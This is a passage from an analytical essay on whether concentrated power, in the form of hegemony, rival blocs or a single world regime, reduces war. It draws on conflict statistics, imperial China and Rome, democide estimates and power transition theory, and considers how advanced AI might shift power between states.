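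This is some of the best evidence that concentration helps with the wars that matter most, but it isn't very strong. Wayman measured a war's size by adding up the months each country spent at war, so a long war with little fighting could count as larger than a short, bloody one. He also presents the analysis as preliminary, and the result shrinks when he divides the categories differently. He measured concentration by the share held by the top two powers, so his results apply as much to a world led by two rivals as to one with a single leader.

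The results for alliances were less consistent. In the twentieth century, war tended to increase after the great powers moved into opposed blocs, but in the nineteenth the opposite happened. Wayman suggests that rising hostility in the nineteenth century may have led states to leave their alliances to keep their options open, and also to go to war. Loose alliances would then have accompanied war without causing it. If the twentieth-century pattern held for AI, two tightly organised blocs would probably fight more often than two leading powers with looser ties to their partners.

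The political scientist Edward Mansfield reported in 1992 that wars involving major powers were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and rarer when it was very evenly spread or very concentrated. If that is right, a move from rivalry towards dominance could raise the risk of war before lowering it.

Whether concentrated power brings peace may also depend on how the great powers treat one another. One measure of their coordination adds a point if nearly all of them belong to the same security organisations or congresses, adds another if nearly all belong to an alliance that is not aimed at any of the others, and subtracts one and a half points if some are allied against another. The years just after 1815 score highest, the Cold War years from 1950 to 1970 lowest, and the years after 1995 in between. Statistical models for 1816 to 2007 that combine this score with measures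 of concentration suggest that a more peaceful world needs both concentrated power and coordination among the great powers.

This is encouraging for a jointly governed regime. It suggests that a dominant state might not keep the peace well unless it worked with the other major powers, and that a council of roughly equal powers might not be enough either. But great powers coordinate most easily when they have little to fight about, so the score may partly reflect an existing peace.

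### Peace inside international orders

The three arrangements differ in who makes and enforces the rules, which a count of great powers doesn't show. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller came closer to this question in *Only the Dead* (2019) by comparing conflict within and between international orders. *Have We Seen the End of War?*, Law & Liberty's review of the book, describes his definition of an order as a security arrangement among several states that includes at least one major power and rests on principles that could in theory apply everywhere. His examples include the Concert of Europe, the Western liberal order and the Soviet communist order.

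Braumoeller was mainly responding to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that war was in long-term decline. Braumoeller measured how often states started conflicts relative to their opportunities to do so, because a simple count of conflicts would rise as the number of states grew. Fifty states form 1,225 possible pairs, while 200 form 19,900.

Braumoeller then used a computer to search for years in which the rate of conflict changed. He told 80,000 Hours that the method compares the years before and after each possible turning point, then shuffles the data thousands of times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The method used only the conflict data, but two of the turning points it found were the early 1850s, when the Concert of Europe was breaking down, and the end of the Cold War. This led him to suspect that international orders had something to do with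 the changes.

He found that states in the same order fought each other less than states in different orders did. The most peaceful periods were the Concert of Europe and the years after the Cold War, when a single order prevailed. On its face, this supports a single enforcement regime over rival blocs.

The Concert of Europe is the nearest historical example of joint government by great powers. After defeating Napoleon, Europe's monarchies agreed to prevent further revolutions and manage disputes together. They had no permanent headquarters and met only when problems arose, but they were willing to intervene by force. Braumoeller described the four decades after the Napoleonic Wars as by far the most peaceful on record in Europe. He told 80,000 Hours that the great powers had for a time put peace ahead of their growing differences over how countries should be governed. Then Russia, Britain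 and France stumbled into the Crimean War, which none of them really wanted. Once they stopped acting together, Prussia had much less reason not to take territory.

The comparison has limits. The members of the Concert had just been through two decades of war brought on by revolution, and fear of another revolution united them. Their order also covered only Europe, and the data on wars between states leave out most of the fighting Europeans did elsewhere. Britain's wars against Indian rulers, for instance, appear in a separate list of colonial wars, because the database does not count those rulers' territories as states.

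The Soviet order looked more like dominance by one state. Braumoeller found that it was also relatively peaceful, though under threat of force. Its members rarely fought one another, but the Soviet army invaded Hungary in 1956 and, with several allies, Czechoslovakia in 1968. A strong enforcer can therefore prevent wars between the members of its order and still attack them itself. Fighting can also break out inside a state or empire, and data on wars between states do not count it.

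Braumoeller agreed in the 80,000 Hours interview that a hegemon able to provide security for every country would bring more peace. He thought the United States fell short of this role less because it lacked military strength than because it chose to limit its security guarantees mainly to democracies. Bringing China into a wider arrangement would mean overlooking its treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A regime that covered the whole world would have to include governments that its leading members found intolerable, or change them.

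He was less clear about rival orders. In the same interview, he said that relations outside any order were generally worse than relations between members of different orders. But in a later article, he and his colleagues wrote that most conflict occurs between states in different orders. The difference matters because, if states outside every order are in the most danger, two blocs that took in the whole world could be safer than a world with no blocs, even if one global order would be safer still.

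### Do orders make peace or gather peaceful states?

The comparison between orders also has a selection problem. In the white paper *International Order and Armed Conflict*, Braumoeller distinguishes between a constraining effect, in which an order changes how its members behave, and a screening effect, in which the states that join were already likely to behave that way. He writes that scholars do not know whether NATO and the European Union made their members peaceful or attracted countries already inclined towards peace.

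Screening alone could explain why war is less likely within orders than between them, if orders admit countries that were already unlikely to fight each other. Suppose there are five democracies and five monarchies, which make 20 pairs of the same type and 25 mixed pairs. If each same-type pair has a 1% chance of war in a year and each mixed pair a 4% chance, there will be 1.2 wars a year on average. Now suppose the democracies form one order and the monarchies another, and neither order has any effect on the chance of war. War would be four times as likely between two countries in different orders as between two in the same order, but there would still be an average of 1.2 wars a year.

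Orders that states did not choose are harder to explain this way. Most Eastern European governments had no real choice about joining the Soviet order, and some had serious quarrels with each other. Hungary and Romania, for example, had long disputed Transylvania but did not fight over it while Soviet power lasted. This suggests that the order restrained them, though the Second World War had also left both countries exhausted.

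Van Beek, Lopate and colleagues, including Braumoeller, built a computer model in *Hierarchy and war* (2024) to study how international orders and wars affect each other. In the paper, a "hierarchy" is a group of states in which a strong state protects the others in return for benefits such as military bases or votes at the United Nations.

The model has 200 states, three of which can lead a hierarchy. Each state has material interests, such as land, and views about how countries should be governed. The further apart two states are, the more likely they are to have a dispute. They then bargain, which can end in war because neither knows exactly how much the other would lose by fighting. Members of a hierarchy have better information about their opponents, and their leader increases the losses of any outsider who fights them. A state usually loses more by joining a hierarchy if its views on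 government are far from the leader's. In each round, every state joins the hierarchy that serves it best or stays out of them all.

Van Beek and colleagues ran their model for 50 rounds to let it settle, then changed one feature and ran it for 50 more. They repeated this 200 times. When hierarchies supplied better information or made war costlier for opponents, there were fewer wars both within and between hierarchies. When disputes became more about how countries should be governed, wars within hierarchies fell but wars between them rose. States with similar views had joined the same hierarchies, so the states most likely to fight each other were in different ones. In the model, this sorting changed where wars happened but did not increase the total number.

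The model also suggests a possible reason why periods with several orders have been more violent. Danger makes protection more attractive, so more states join hierarchies. This reduces the danger, but usually not by enough to cancel the original increase. Similarly, streets with many burglar alarms can have more burglaries than other streets, even if every alarm works. Van Beek and colleagues point out that tension between the United States and the Soviet Union grew before the two Cold War orders formed.

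This weakens the historical case for merging rival blocs into one regime. If the blocs are mostly a symptom of hostility, putting all the states under one authority will not remove the hostility. A regime that covers everyone also can't exclude the most quarrelsome states, so it would lose any benefit of screening members and depend entirely on its power to constrain them. The peace inside NATO may therefore be a poor guide to how peaceful a regime that included the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan would be.

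Van Beek and colleagues simplify their model by assuming that leaders of hierarchies always keep their promises and never force anyone to join. The first assumption removes the commitment problem between an enforcer and its subjects. They also assume that the two sides in a war are equally likely to win, so the model can't show what happens when one state can defeat all the others. The model counts wars without measuring their size, so a war between two nuclear-armed leaders would count no more than a border war.

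Some of its less hopeful results are still useful. Members of a hierarchy can use their protection to demand more from outsiders, so a state may join to exploit its neighbours. And if governments gradually forget how destructive a great war can be, they see less need for protection and start to leave, which makes another war more likely. A jointly governed regime set up in response to an AI crisis could weaken in the same way.

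Formal agreements are also an unreliable sign of peace. *Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict* reports that groups of states with similar UN votes and speeches had less conflict, but groups linked by cooperation agreements did not, and had more in one version of the analysis. States may sign agreements because they already have something to quarrel about, and states that interact more have more chances to fall out. So more AI agreements between the United States and China would not necessarily mean that the risk of war was falling.

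### Why a few quiet decades prove little

Comparing periods would be hard even with a perfect method, because wars vary enormously in size. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000 in the smallest to more than 16.6 million in the Second World War. Clauset confirmed what the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had noticed decades earlier, that wars above a certain size follow a power law. Very large wars are therefore rare, but not nearly as rare as people tend to expect.

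Under a power law, the chance that a war reaches a given size falls by the same proportion each time that size is multiplied by ten. Clauset estimates that it falls by about 70%, so for every 100 wars with at least 7,000 battle deaths, there should be about 30 with at least 70,000, nine with at least 700,000 and two or three with at least 7 million. Because the largest wars are so rare, people could go a long time without seeing one and wrongly conclude that such wars no longer happen.

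Clauset tested whether the risk of large wars changed after the Second World War. From 1823 to 1939, a war with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, one began every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the post-war one. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century to be strong evidence that the risk had changed.

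In the same model, the chance of at least one war the size of the Second World War is 43% per century, or about one such war every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of having none in any given 22 years is 87%, so their absence between 1990 and 2011 is what one would expect even if unipolarity made no difference. The chance of having none would fall to 5% only over a period of around 480 years.

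In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from a much longer but less reliable record. They studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties, including civilians, and found no trend in the timing of large wars over the past 500 years. They checked that their results would hold even if a third of the conflicts were missing. They also estimate that the true average size of a war is at least 1.5 times the recorded average, because the worst possible wars are so rare that the historical record underrepresents them.

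Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives an average wait of 136 years between conflicts with at least 10 million casualties. If these conflicts occur at random, the chance of having none in any 70-year period is about 60%.

People have mistaken a lull for a trend before. In 1858, the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that war was steadily declining, since Britain had recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace (quoted in *Forecasting*, 2020). In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) noted that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, apart from the arguable case of Russia and Ukraine, but left open whether this was a trend. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

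Reiter and two colleagues found several wars missing from the standard dataset, the Correlates of War, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s and between Indonesia and Malaysia in the 1960s. They also count the Soviet Union as a participant in the Korean War, where its pilots fought American ones. All of these cases come from the Cold War, so the standard data make bipolarity look somewhat more peaceful than it was.

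The way researchers adjust for population matters even more. Wohlforth thinks the chance that any individual will die in organised violence may be the best measure of war. But Clauset points out that the world's population has grown so much that dividing war deaths by it nearly always makes war seem to decline. A war that killed ten million people would count for a quarter as much in a world of eight billion as in a world of two billion. Dividing by the number of possible pairs of states also tends to create an apparent decline. Braumoeller did something close to this and still found no long-term fall, which makes the result more striking. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), which uses war sizes without any such adjustment, also finds no evidence of a decline between 1816 and 2007.

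The distribution of power may still affect how often wars happen or how large they are. Clauset says only that any change since 1945 can't have been dramatic. A regime that cut the risk of a world war by a third would be enormously valuable, but it would probably take centuries of data to detect the reduction.

Nuclear weapons make the Cold War a poor test of Waltz's theory, and they also make it even harder to compare the periods before and after 1945. Any improvement since then could be due to nuclear weapons, to the smaller number of great powers or to both. Comparing bipolarity with unipolarity avoids this problem because both periods had nuclear weapons, but there has been only one modern period of each. Nuclear weapons may also have made major wars less likely but the worst ones far larger, which records of past battle deaths cannot show.

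*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. It finds that wars become very large mainly because the fighting intensifies, and that a war's length explains little of its size. From one year to the next, a war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to ease off, but wars between states remained at risk of growing further.

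On Clauset's figures, about one war in 84 reaches the size of the Second World War. If that rate applied to the wars of a lone great power, its frequent small wars would be a serious danger, because any of them could escalate. If such wars stay small because no other great power can join in, as Monteiro's theory and Wayman's figures both suggest, they would add much less to the risk of catastrophe. The four American wars after 1989 are too few to settle the question. Even if each had a one in 84 chance of becoming another world war, there was a 95% chance that none would.

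## Do single regimes end mass violence or move it inside?

A world government would have no other states to fight, so it should be judged by how many people die in rebellions, civil wars and massacres inside it. The closest evidence comes from imperial China and Rome, each of which dominated most of the world its subjects knew for centuries at a time.

### How often one power absorbed the rest

Waltz's balance-of-power theory fits the failed French and German bids to dominate Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) examines older and mostly non-European systems, including the ancient Middle East, India, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, and the Chinese kingdoms that Qin had conquered by 221 BC. In most of these cases, one power came to dominate the others.

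They suggest several reasons why balancing fails, besides the temptation to leave it to others. Some states join the strongest power for a share of the spoils. When several states are ambitious, others may not know which one to resist. The rising power can also buy off members of a coalition one at a time, or bribe officials inside an enemy state. Often, the main limit on an empire's size was how much land its officials and messengers could manage.

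This evidence suggests that a single regime is more achievable than Waltz's theory implies, but not that it would be more peaceful. Kaufman and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of peace. They also call a system hierarchical if one power dominates most of it, so even their clearest cases had rivals. Rome faced the Parthian Empire to the east and German tribes to the north. Expansion also tended to create new rivals, because pressure from the empire led tribes on the frontier to organise themselves into states. A regime that covered the planet would avoid this problem because it would have no frontier.

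Rome's internal record is mixed. Most of the interior was at peace for about two centuries after Augustus became the first emperor in 27 BC, apart from a civil war in AD 69 and some very bloody revolts, especially in Judaea. Then, between 235 and 284, Roman armies repeatedly proclaimed their own generals emperor and fought one another. More than twenty emperors ruled in those fifty years, and most died violently.

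### Steady growth and sudden collapse

China and western Europe make a better comparison because they are similar in area but only China was usually united. According to *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018), a single government ruled China for a total of 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800. After the fall of Rome, no ruler held a large part of Europe together for more than a few decades, and by 1300 Europe had 114 independent states.

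European states fought one another more often, but China had more of the deadliest wars. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe. The Chinese wars include the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the Mongol invasions, and the Manchu conquest after the Ming dynasty fell in the seventeenth century. Most of the victims died of disease or hunger as the empire collapsed. The death tolls are very rough estimates, and China usually had more people than western Europe, so a war that killed the same share of the population was more likely to kill over five million there.

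Ko and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which a continent is a line, with people spread evenly along it and enemies who may attack from one end or both. Each government chooses where to put its capital and how much to spend on its army. The army gets weaker with distance from the capital, and if a government leaves too many people unprotected, there is a revolution.

In this model, an empire that rules the whole line and has no outside enemies needs no army. Two states sharing the line would have to arm against each other even without outside enemies, which is wasteful. But when outsiders attack, the empire protects only as many people as it must to prevent a revolution. The two states protect at least as many and often more, because the armies they built against each other also keep invaders out. The empire may find it cheaper to keep its people content with low taxes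 than to defend all of them. This fits tax records from 1750, when the average European state collected about five times as much silver per person as China did.

Under the model, an empire's population should grow faster in quiet times and fall further in bad ones. China's population did swing more widely than Europe's. It fell by about 30 million, to 75 million, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest, and may have fallen by up to another quarter when the Mongol dynasty collapsed in the following century. The only comparable drop across Europe after the fall of Rome came from the Black Death, an epidemic rather than a war.

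Long-run averages can hide this difference. An empire that loses 30% of its people once every 300 years needs only about 0.12 percentage points of extra population growth a year to make up the loss. It could therefore match its divided neighbours in population and live more comfortably than they do for most of its history, yet still be much worse at avoiding catastrophe.

Collapsing governments stop counting people accurately, so official records exaggerate the population losses that follow the end of a dynasty. In official figures, the Chinese population fell from more than 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty collapsed in the third century. A modern estimate puts the later figure at 23 million, which would still mean that the population fell by more than half.

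The effect of unity is also hard to separate from the effect of China's position. Nomads from the Eurasian steppe attacked China far more than they attacked western Europe, and all three of the wars named above involved nomadic peoples or a general of nomadic origin. A world regime would face no such invaders, but it would also have to stay united without the common enemy that helped keep China together. Small states lacked the resources to resist the nomads alone, and Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of unification by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points.

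### The Taiping war

China came closer to having no serious rival on land after 1755, when the Qing dynasty conquered the Zunghar khanate, the last major nomadic empire in Asia. Ko and colleagues note that China's real military spending then shrank steadily until the 1850s. The worst war in the empire's history began inside the country in 1850.

Hong Xiuquan, the rebels' leader, had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations and came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers, the Taiping, captured Nanjing in 1853 and held it as their capital until 1864. *Property Rights, State Capacity, and Social Capacity*, by Lai, Xu and Yang, describes the conditions behind the revolt. The population had tripled in a century while farmland had barely changed, record cold had brought natural disasters, and Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War. The long peace had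 therefore added to the pressure by letting the population grow.

Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of more than three. Lai and colleagues cite the historian Ping-ti Ho's figure of 20 to 30 million. *The Late Qing Empire in Global History* gives 25 to 40 million, out of a population of roughly 340 million around 1860. The history website Weapons and Warfare reports a 1999 study by Chinese researchers, who put the deaths at 70 million.

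| Estimate | Deaths | Share of 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Ho | 20–30 million | 6–9% |
| *The Late Qing Empire in Global History* | 25–40 million | 7–12% |
| Chinese researchers, 1999 | 70 million | 21% |

China had no reliable censuses at the time, so researchers usually project how large the population would have become without the war and compare that with later figures. The result depends heavily on the growth rate they assume, and it combines people who died, people who moved away and people who were never born. The 1999 study estimated some of these groups separately. For the five worst-hit provinces, it attributed 57 million of the missing people to deaths and another 30 million to lower birth rates. Critics reply that nobody can know how many of the 57 million had settled elsewhere.

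The Taiping war counts as a catastrophic conflict by any of these estimates, since even 20 million deaths would put it on the scale of the First World War. Bostrom's 15% threshold for the devastation of civilisation, applied to China's population alone, would have meant 51 million deaths, which is above the usual estimates but below the one from 1999.

The government in Beijing was too weak to win by itself. It let local leaders raise their own militias and taxes, and it came to depend on Zeng Guofan, a scholar and official whose Hunan Army was loyal to him personally. The British also fought the Taiping, mostly to protect their trade. When Zeng's forces took Nanjing, he was the most powerful man in China, and the court was terrified of him. According to stories told for generations, several of his commanders urged him to make himself emperor. Instead, he began disbanding his army within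 a month, because he never doubted the emperor's right to rule.

A second civil war might easily have followed if Zeng had been a different man. The role of outsiders is harder to judge. British intervention helped save the dynasty, but Weapons and Warfare argues that it also prolonged the fighting around Shanghai. Chinese refugees poured into Shanghai because foreign troops were protecting it. A world regime would leave no foreign power to prolong a civil war, but also no foreign-held city for refugees to flee to.

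Ito Hirobumi, four times prime minister of Japan, thought that saving the Qing had been a mistake. In 1909 he told a British reporter that the dynasty was already finished when the Taiping rose, and that delaying its fall would make it more violent. The dynasty fell soon afterwards, and China went through decades of civil war. Ito could not know that a Taiping victory would have brought peace, and the rebels had been brutal too. But his argument is a reason not to treat a regime's survival as a sign that it is preventing violence.

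### The long peace around China

A dominant power may keep the peace better if it asks less of other states. The political scientist David Kang makes this case in *East Asia Before the West* (2010). He counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. China invaded Vietnam early in the fifteenth century and withdrew after about twenty years, and Japan invaded Korea in the 1590s, when China came to Korea's defence.

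Smaller states sent tribute to the Chinese emperor and acknowledged his higher rank, and in return China usually left them to govern themselves. Kang partly credits China's size and trade. He also thinks Korea, Vietnam and, to a lesser extent, Japan accepted the ranking because they shared much of China's culture, including its writing system and Confucian ideas about government. States that accepted their rank had little reason to fight over it, which fits Wohlforth's argument that clear rankings reduce conflicts over status.

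Critics reply that Kang's record looks peaceful because it leaves out most of the fighting. The Ming and Qing dynasties fought the peoples to their north for centuries. Kang recognises those wars but treats them separately, because the northern peoples did not share the Confucian culture that he thinks kept the peace. His count also leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1636, which came before the Manchus ruled China. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Alastair Iain Johnston argued that Ming leaders saw force as the best way to deal with the Mongols, and used it when they were strong enough. Yuan-kang Wang reached a similar conclusion about the Song and Ming dynasties in *Harmony and War* (2011).

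Both sides could be right about different neighbours. Chinese dominance may have kept the peace mainly with states that already accepted it, while the emperor's armies fought the rest. That would only modestly support an enforcement regime, whose purpose is to compel states that do not agree. The case better supports a regime with narrow powers, because Korea kept its own king, laws and army throughout. Even so, the 473 years of peace that Kang describes include the fall of the Ming dynasty, one of the deadliest episodes in Chinese history.

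### Would a world authority abolish war?

In *Combining Civil and Interstate Wars*, Cunningham and Lemke (2013) put both kinds of war into the same statistical analyses of how wars begin, how long they last and how they end. Most variables had similar effects on both kinds, and Cunningham and Lemke question whether there is any reason to study them separately. If civil and interstate wars share causes, abolishing separate states might remove interstate wars but add to civil ones.

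Fearon's two explanations of war also apply to civil wars, since a government and a rebel group can misjudge each other's strength and doubt each other's promises. A world authority would make any future war between China and India a civil war. It would prevent that war only if it also changed what the two sides knew, what they could promise or what they could hope to win.

A strong authority might do all three. Cunningham and Lemke's finding concerns the effects of particular variables, not whether a country's regions are as likely to fight as neighbouring countries. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, while Bavaria and Saxony, once separate kingdoms, have not fought each other since they joined the German Empire. Many civil wars happen where governments are weak, so they are a poor guide to what would happen under a government with overwhelming force.

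But commitment problems can be worse in civil wars. After an interstate war, both sides usually keep their armies and go home. After a civil war, the rebels normally have to disarm and then live under the government they fought. Barbara Walter argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that this is why so many civil war peace talks fail, and that settlements are much more likely to succeed when an outside power guarantees the rebels' safety.

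A world regime could give that guarantee when two groups of its subjects were fighting each other. If rebels were fighting the regime itself, nobody would be left to protect them after they surrendered. They might keep fighting even when they were losing, because surrender could be as dangerous as defeat. A single regime should therefore be better at ending wars among its subjects than wars against itself.

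### Governments that kill their subjects

Counting both kinds of war still leaves out people killed by a government they weren't fighting. The political scientist R. J. Rummel called the murder of people by a government "democide". In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle. He concluded that the more power a government has, and the fewer checks on it, the more people it is likely to kill.

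Rummel's numbers are very uncertain. He gathered high and low estimates from published works and chose a figure between them, so if most of the published estimates were too high, his were too. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, but most historians who have worked in the Soviet archives give much lower figures. Tomislav Dulić, a historian of the Balkans, found that Rummel had greatly overestimated the killings in Yugoslavia under Tito. Rummel later raised his world total to 262 million, mainly by adding deaths under colonial rule and in the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961. Whether a famine counts as murder depends on what the leaders knew and intended.

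Even if the 1994 total were twice the true figure, governments would still have murdered more than twice as many people as died in battle. But the total includes foreigners, such as the millions of Poles and Soviet citizens whom Nazi Germany killed in occupied territory, as well as governments' own people. Much of the killing also happened during wars between states or in preparation for them. Stalin's government, for example, shot many people in the 1930s because it suspected them of working for foreign enemies.

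A single regime would lose that excuse for killing, because it would have no foreign enemies, but nobody outside could stop it if it killed anyway. Vietnam invaded Cambodia mainly for its own security, but the invasion ended the Khmer Rouge's rule and its mass killing in 1979. By then the government had caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of the population in under four years. Other people have survived massacres by crossing a border. If removing rivals made governments less likely to kill but allowed a murderous one to continue for decades, total deaths could rise or fall.

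Independent groups inside a country can give people some protection from their own government. Lai and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures that the Taiping rebels had occupied with similar prefectures they had not occupied, and found that the famine of 1959 to 1961 was 21% less severe in the occupied ones. The difference was larger in areas the Taiping took late in the war, where local elites had led the resistance and later founded many charities. Lai and colleagues think that strong local organisations reduced the damage from decisions made in Beijing. The link is tentative because much else happened in the century between the two events. Still, it suggests that people who design a single regime should consider what to leave outside its control.

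### Which causes of collapse AI could remove

Empires often broke up because they were too large to run. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier and one porter could carry enough food for an 18-day march, but that a 31-day march would require three porters. In Ko and colleagues' model, divided states handle threats from several directions better than an empire does only if armies weaken quickly with distance. Aircraft and instant communications have already reduced this loss of strength, and AI could reduce it further by managing supplies and coordinating forces in many places at once.

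AI could also give the central government much more information about the provinces. During the famine, Chinese officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the government took grain from starving people. Satellite images and automated checks would have exposed many of those reports as false. But better information only helps if the rulers want it. Chinese leaders received some accurate warnings in 1959, and Mao purged Peng Dehuai, the defence minister who had criticised the policy.

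Disloyal soldiers were another common cause of collapse. An Lushan was a Tang dynasty general when he rebelled, and Roman emperors had good reason to fear successful commanders. Automated forces would not develop personal loyalty to their general, but someone would still control them, and a person who seized that control could be harder to resist than a rebellious general.

After about 1300, China's periods of disunity became much shorter. Historians often credit stronger institutions, especially the examinations for officials, which weakened the great local families. Collapse became less common, but the fall of the Ming and the Taiping war both came later. AI might similarly make a single regime's breakdowns rarer without making them smaller.

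Succession would probably remain a problem. Rome never had a settled rule for choosing an emperor, and the army often chose. A modern regime could hold elections or appoint leaders for fixed terms, but those rules work only if the loser accepts the result. The more powerful the office, the more the loser has to fear from conceding it. A very capable AI system could count the votes perfectly and still be unable to make the winner's promises to the loser credible.

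Factions at the centre would be dangerous for the same reason. Ko and colleagues argue that empires with two or more military centres of similar strength either behaved like several states or broke into them. Members of a jointly governed regime who had their own automated forces would be in much the same position. Putting all the regime's forces under one command would avoid this, but it would give every faction a stronger reason to fight over that command.

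Contested legitimacy may be the hardest cause to remove. Kaufman and colleagues point out that people attached to a local identity resist imperial rule more fiercely, and that belief in national self-determination helped to end the European empires. The Qing rulers were Manchus, and many of their Chinese subjects never fully accepted them. Revolutionaries in the early twentieth century condemned Zeng Guofan as a traitor to his race for saving the dynasty. Most people today identify with a nation, so a world regime would start with far more subjects who saw it as foreign. AI surveillance might catch a future rebel leader like Hong Xiuquan before he raised an army, but it would not make his followers accept the regime. If the regime suppressed them by killing them, the deaths would count as democide rather than civil war.

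## Would the attempt to create a single regime start the war it is meant to prevent?

Rome and Qin fought for generations to become the only great power in their worlds. A state with a large enough lead in AI might hope to avoid such wars because nobody could resist it, but other governments would probably see the lead coming while they could still resist with their armies and nuclear weapons. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about whether large shifts in power cause great wars and which side starts them.

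### Rising states and falling states

A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). In his account, the strongest state shapes the world's rules to suit itself and its friends. The danger comes from a state that industrialised later, had no part in making the rules, and has grown strong enough to fight for rules that suit it better. Organski thought a large gap in power was safe and an even balance was dangerous, much as Wohlforth later did, whereas balance-of-power theorists usually want rivals to be evenly matched.

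Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980), using national output to measure power from 1860 to 1975. Among pairs of leading states, they found ten cases in which neither state overtook the other, and none of these led to a major war. In ten other cases one state overtook the other, and five of those led to war. The sample is effectively smaller than twenty cases, because a single world war can account for several pairs. Organski had expected the rising state to attack before it caught up, but in these cases the fighting came afterwards.

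Robert Gilpin was less definite about which side attacks. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he described hegemonic war, a war among the great powers that decides which of them will run the international system. States grow at different speeds, while borders, rules and prestige mostly stay as the last great war left them. Eventually a rising state may fight to change the rules. The leading state can try to raise more money or cut its commitments, but Gilpin thought it would also be tempted to defeat the challenger while it still could.

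In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that great wars are usually started by a state that is still strong but expects a steep decline it can't reverse. Germany had the best army in Europe in 1914, but its generals feared that new railways and army reforms would make Russia too strong to defeat by about 1917. Copeland also thinks the number of great powers matters. If there are several, only a state much stronger than each of the others would dare to attack. If there are only two, even a state that is equal or slightly weaker might attack, since it has only one serious opponent.

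| Theory | Who starts the war | When | Most dangerous case with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski and Kugler | A dissatisfied rising state | Around the time it draws level | China catches up with the United States |
| Gilpin | Either side | When power no longer matches who makes the rules | A new leader demands new rules and the old one refuses |
| Copeland | A strong state that expects a steep decline | Before it falls behind | One power sprints ahead and the other sees no way to recover |

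The theories disagree most about what happens when a leader pulls further ahead. For Organski and Kugler, this should be fairly safe because no rival is overtaking the leader. In Copeland's theory, the rival may attack because it is in steep decline relative to the leader. The First World War could support either theory, because Germany was gaining on Britain but expected to fall behind Russia. The war fits Organski and Kugler if Germany's main rival was Britain, and Copeland if it was Russia.

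*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that Organski's theory suits AI because it traces power to population, economic output and political capacity, and AI affects all of these. The argument is conceptual and is not tested against data. If it is right, power could shift much faster than Organski had in mind. Populations and factories grow slowly, so a government could see a rival's rise decades ahead. If AI systems can do the work of people, a country's relative power might change in a few years.

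### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, brought the subject to a wide audience with *Destined for War* (2017). He found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. He called the pattern "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athenian growth. Many readers have taken 12 out of 16 as roughly the odds of war between the United States and China, though Allison doesn't claim that such a war is inevitable.

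Critics object to how Allison selects and codes his cases. His four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since 1990. The German case hardly belongs on the list, since Britain and France were Germany's allies. Without it, the share that ended in war rises to 80%. But a search for dramatic rivalries tends to miss power transitions that passed quietly. If Allison missed eight of those, adding them to his original list would lower the share to half.

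Some of the wars also fit his pattern badly. He treats Japan in 1941 as the rising power and the United States as the ruling one, although the American economy was several times larger. Japan attacked partly because an American oil embargo was about to cripple its forces, so it looks more like Copeland's falling state than a challenger about to take the lead.

Allison's cases also lack a comparison group. Several of them last for many decades, and great powers in earlier centuries fought often. A pair of states with a 2% chance of war each year has a 64% chance of at least one war in 50 years, even if neither is rising. To show that power transitions make war more likely, Allison would need to compare these pairs with similar pairs whose relative power was steady over similar periods.

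Even if every case is classified correctly, a sample of 16 is compatible with a true rate of war from about 48% to 93%. Both cases since 1945 ended peacefully, which may mean that nuclear weapons have changed the odds. Few of the rivalries involved anything like an attempt to build a regime that no state could defy. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany came closest, and both attempts led to enormous wars, but neither state had a lead that made resistance look hopeless.

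### Why a falling state might attack

Fearon and Powell explain how a state that is losing power could choose war even if it knows war is wasteful. Suppose two states divide the income from a disputed region, which is worth 1 in each period. Each values next period's income at 0.9 times the same income now, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. The winner of a war takes the whole stream permanently, but the war costs each side 0.1 per period, or 1 in total at today's value.

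In a simple example, a falling state has a 50% chance of winning a war now but will have only a 10% chance next period. Winning is worth 10 and fighting subtracts 1, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to it. The rising state would like to buy it off but can hand over at most 1 this period. Next period, the falling state's threat to fight will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so it can't count on getting anything more. The falling state attacks because the best peaceful offer is worth only 1.

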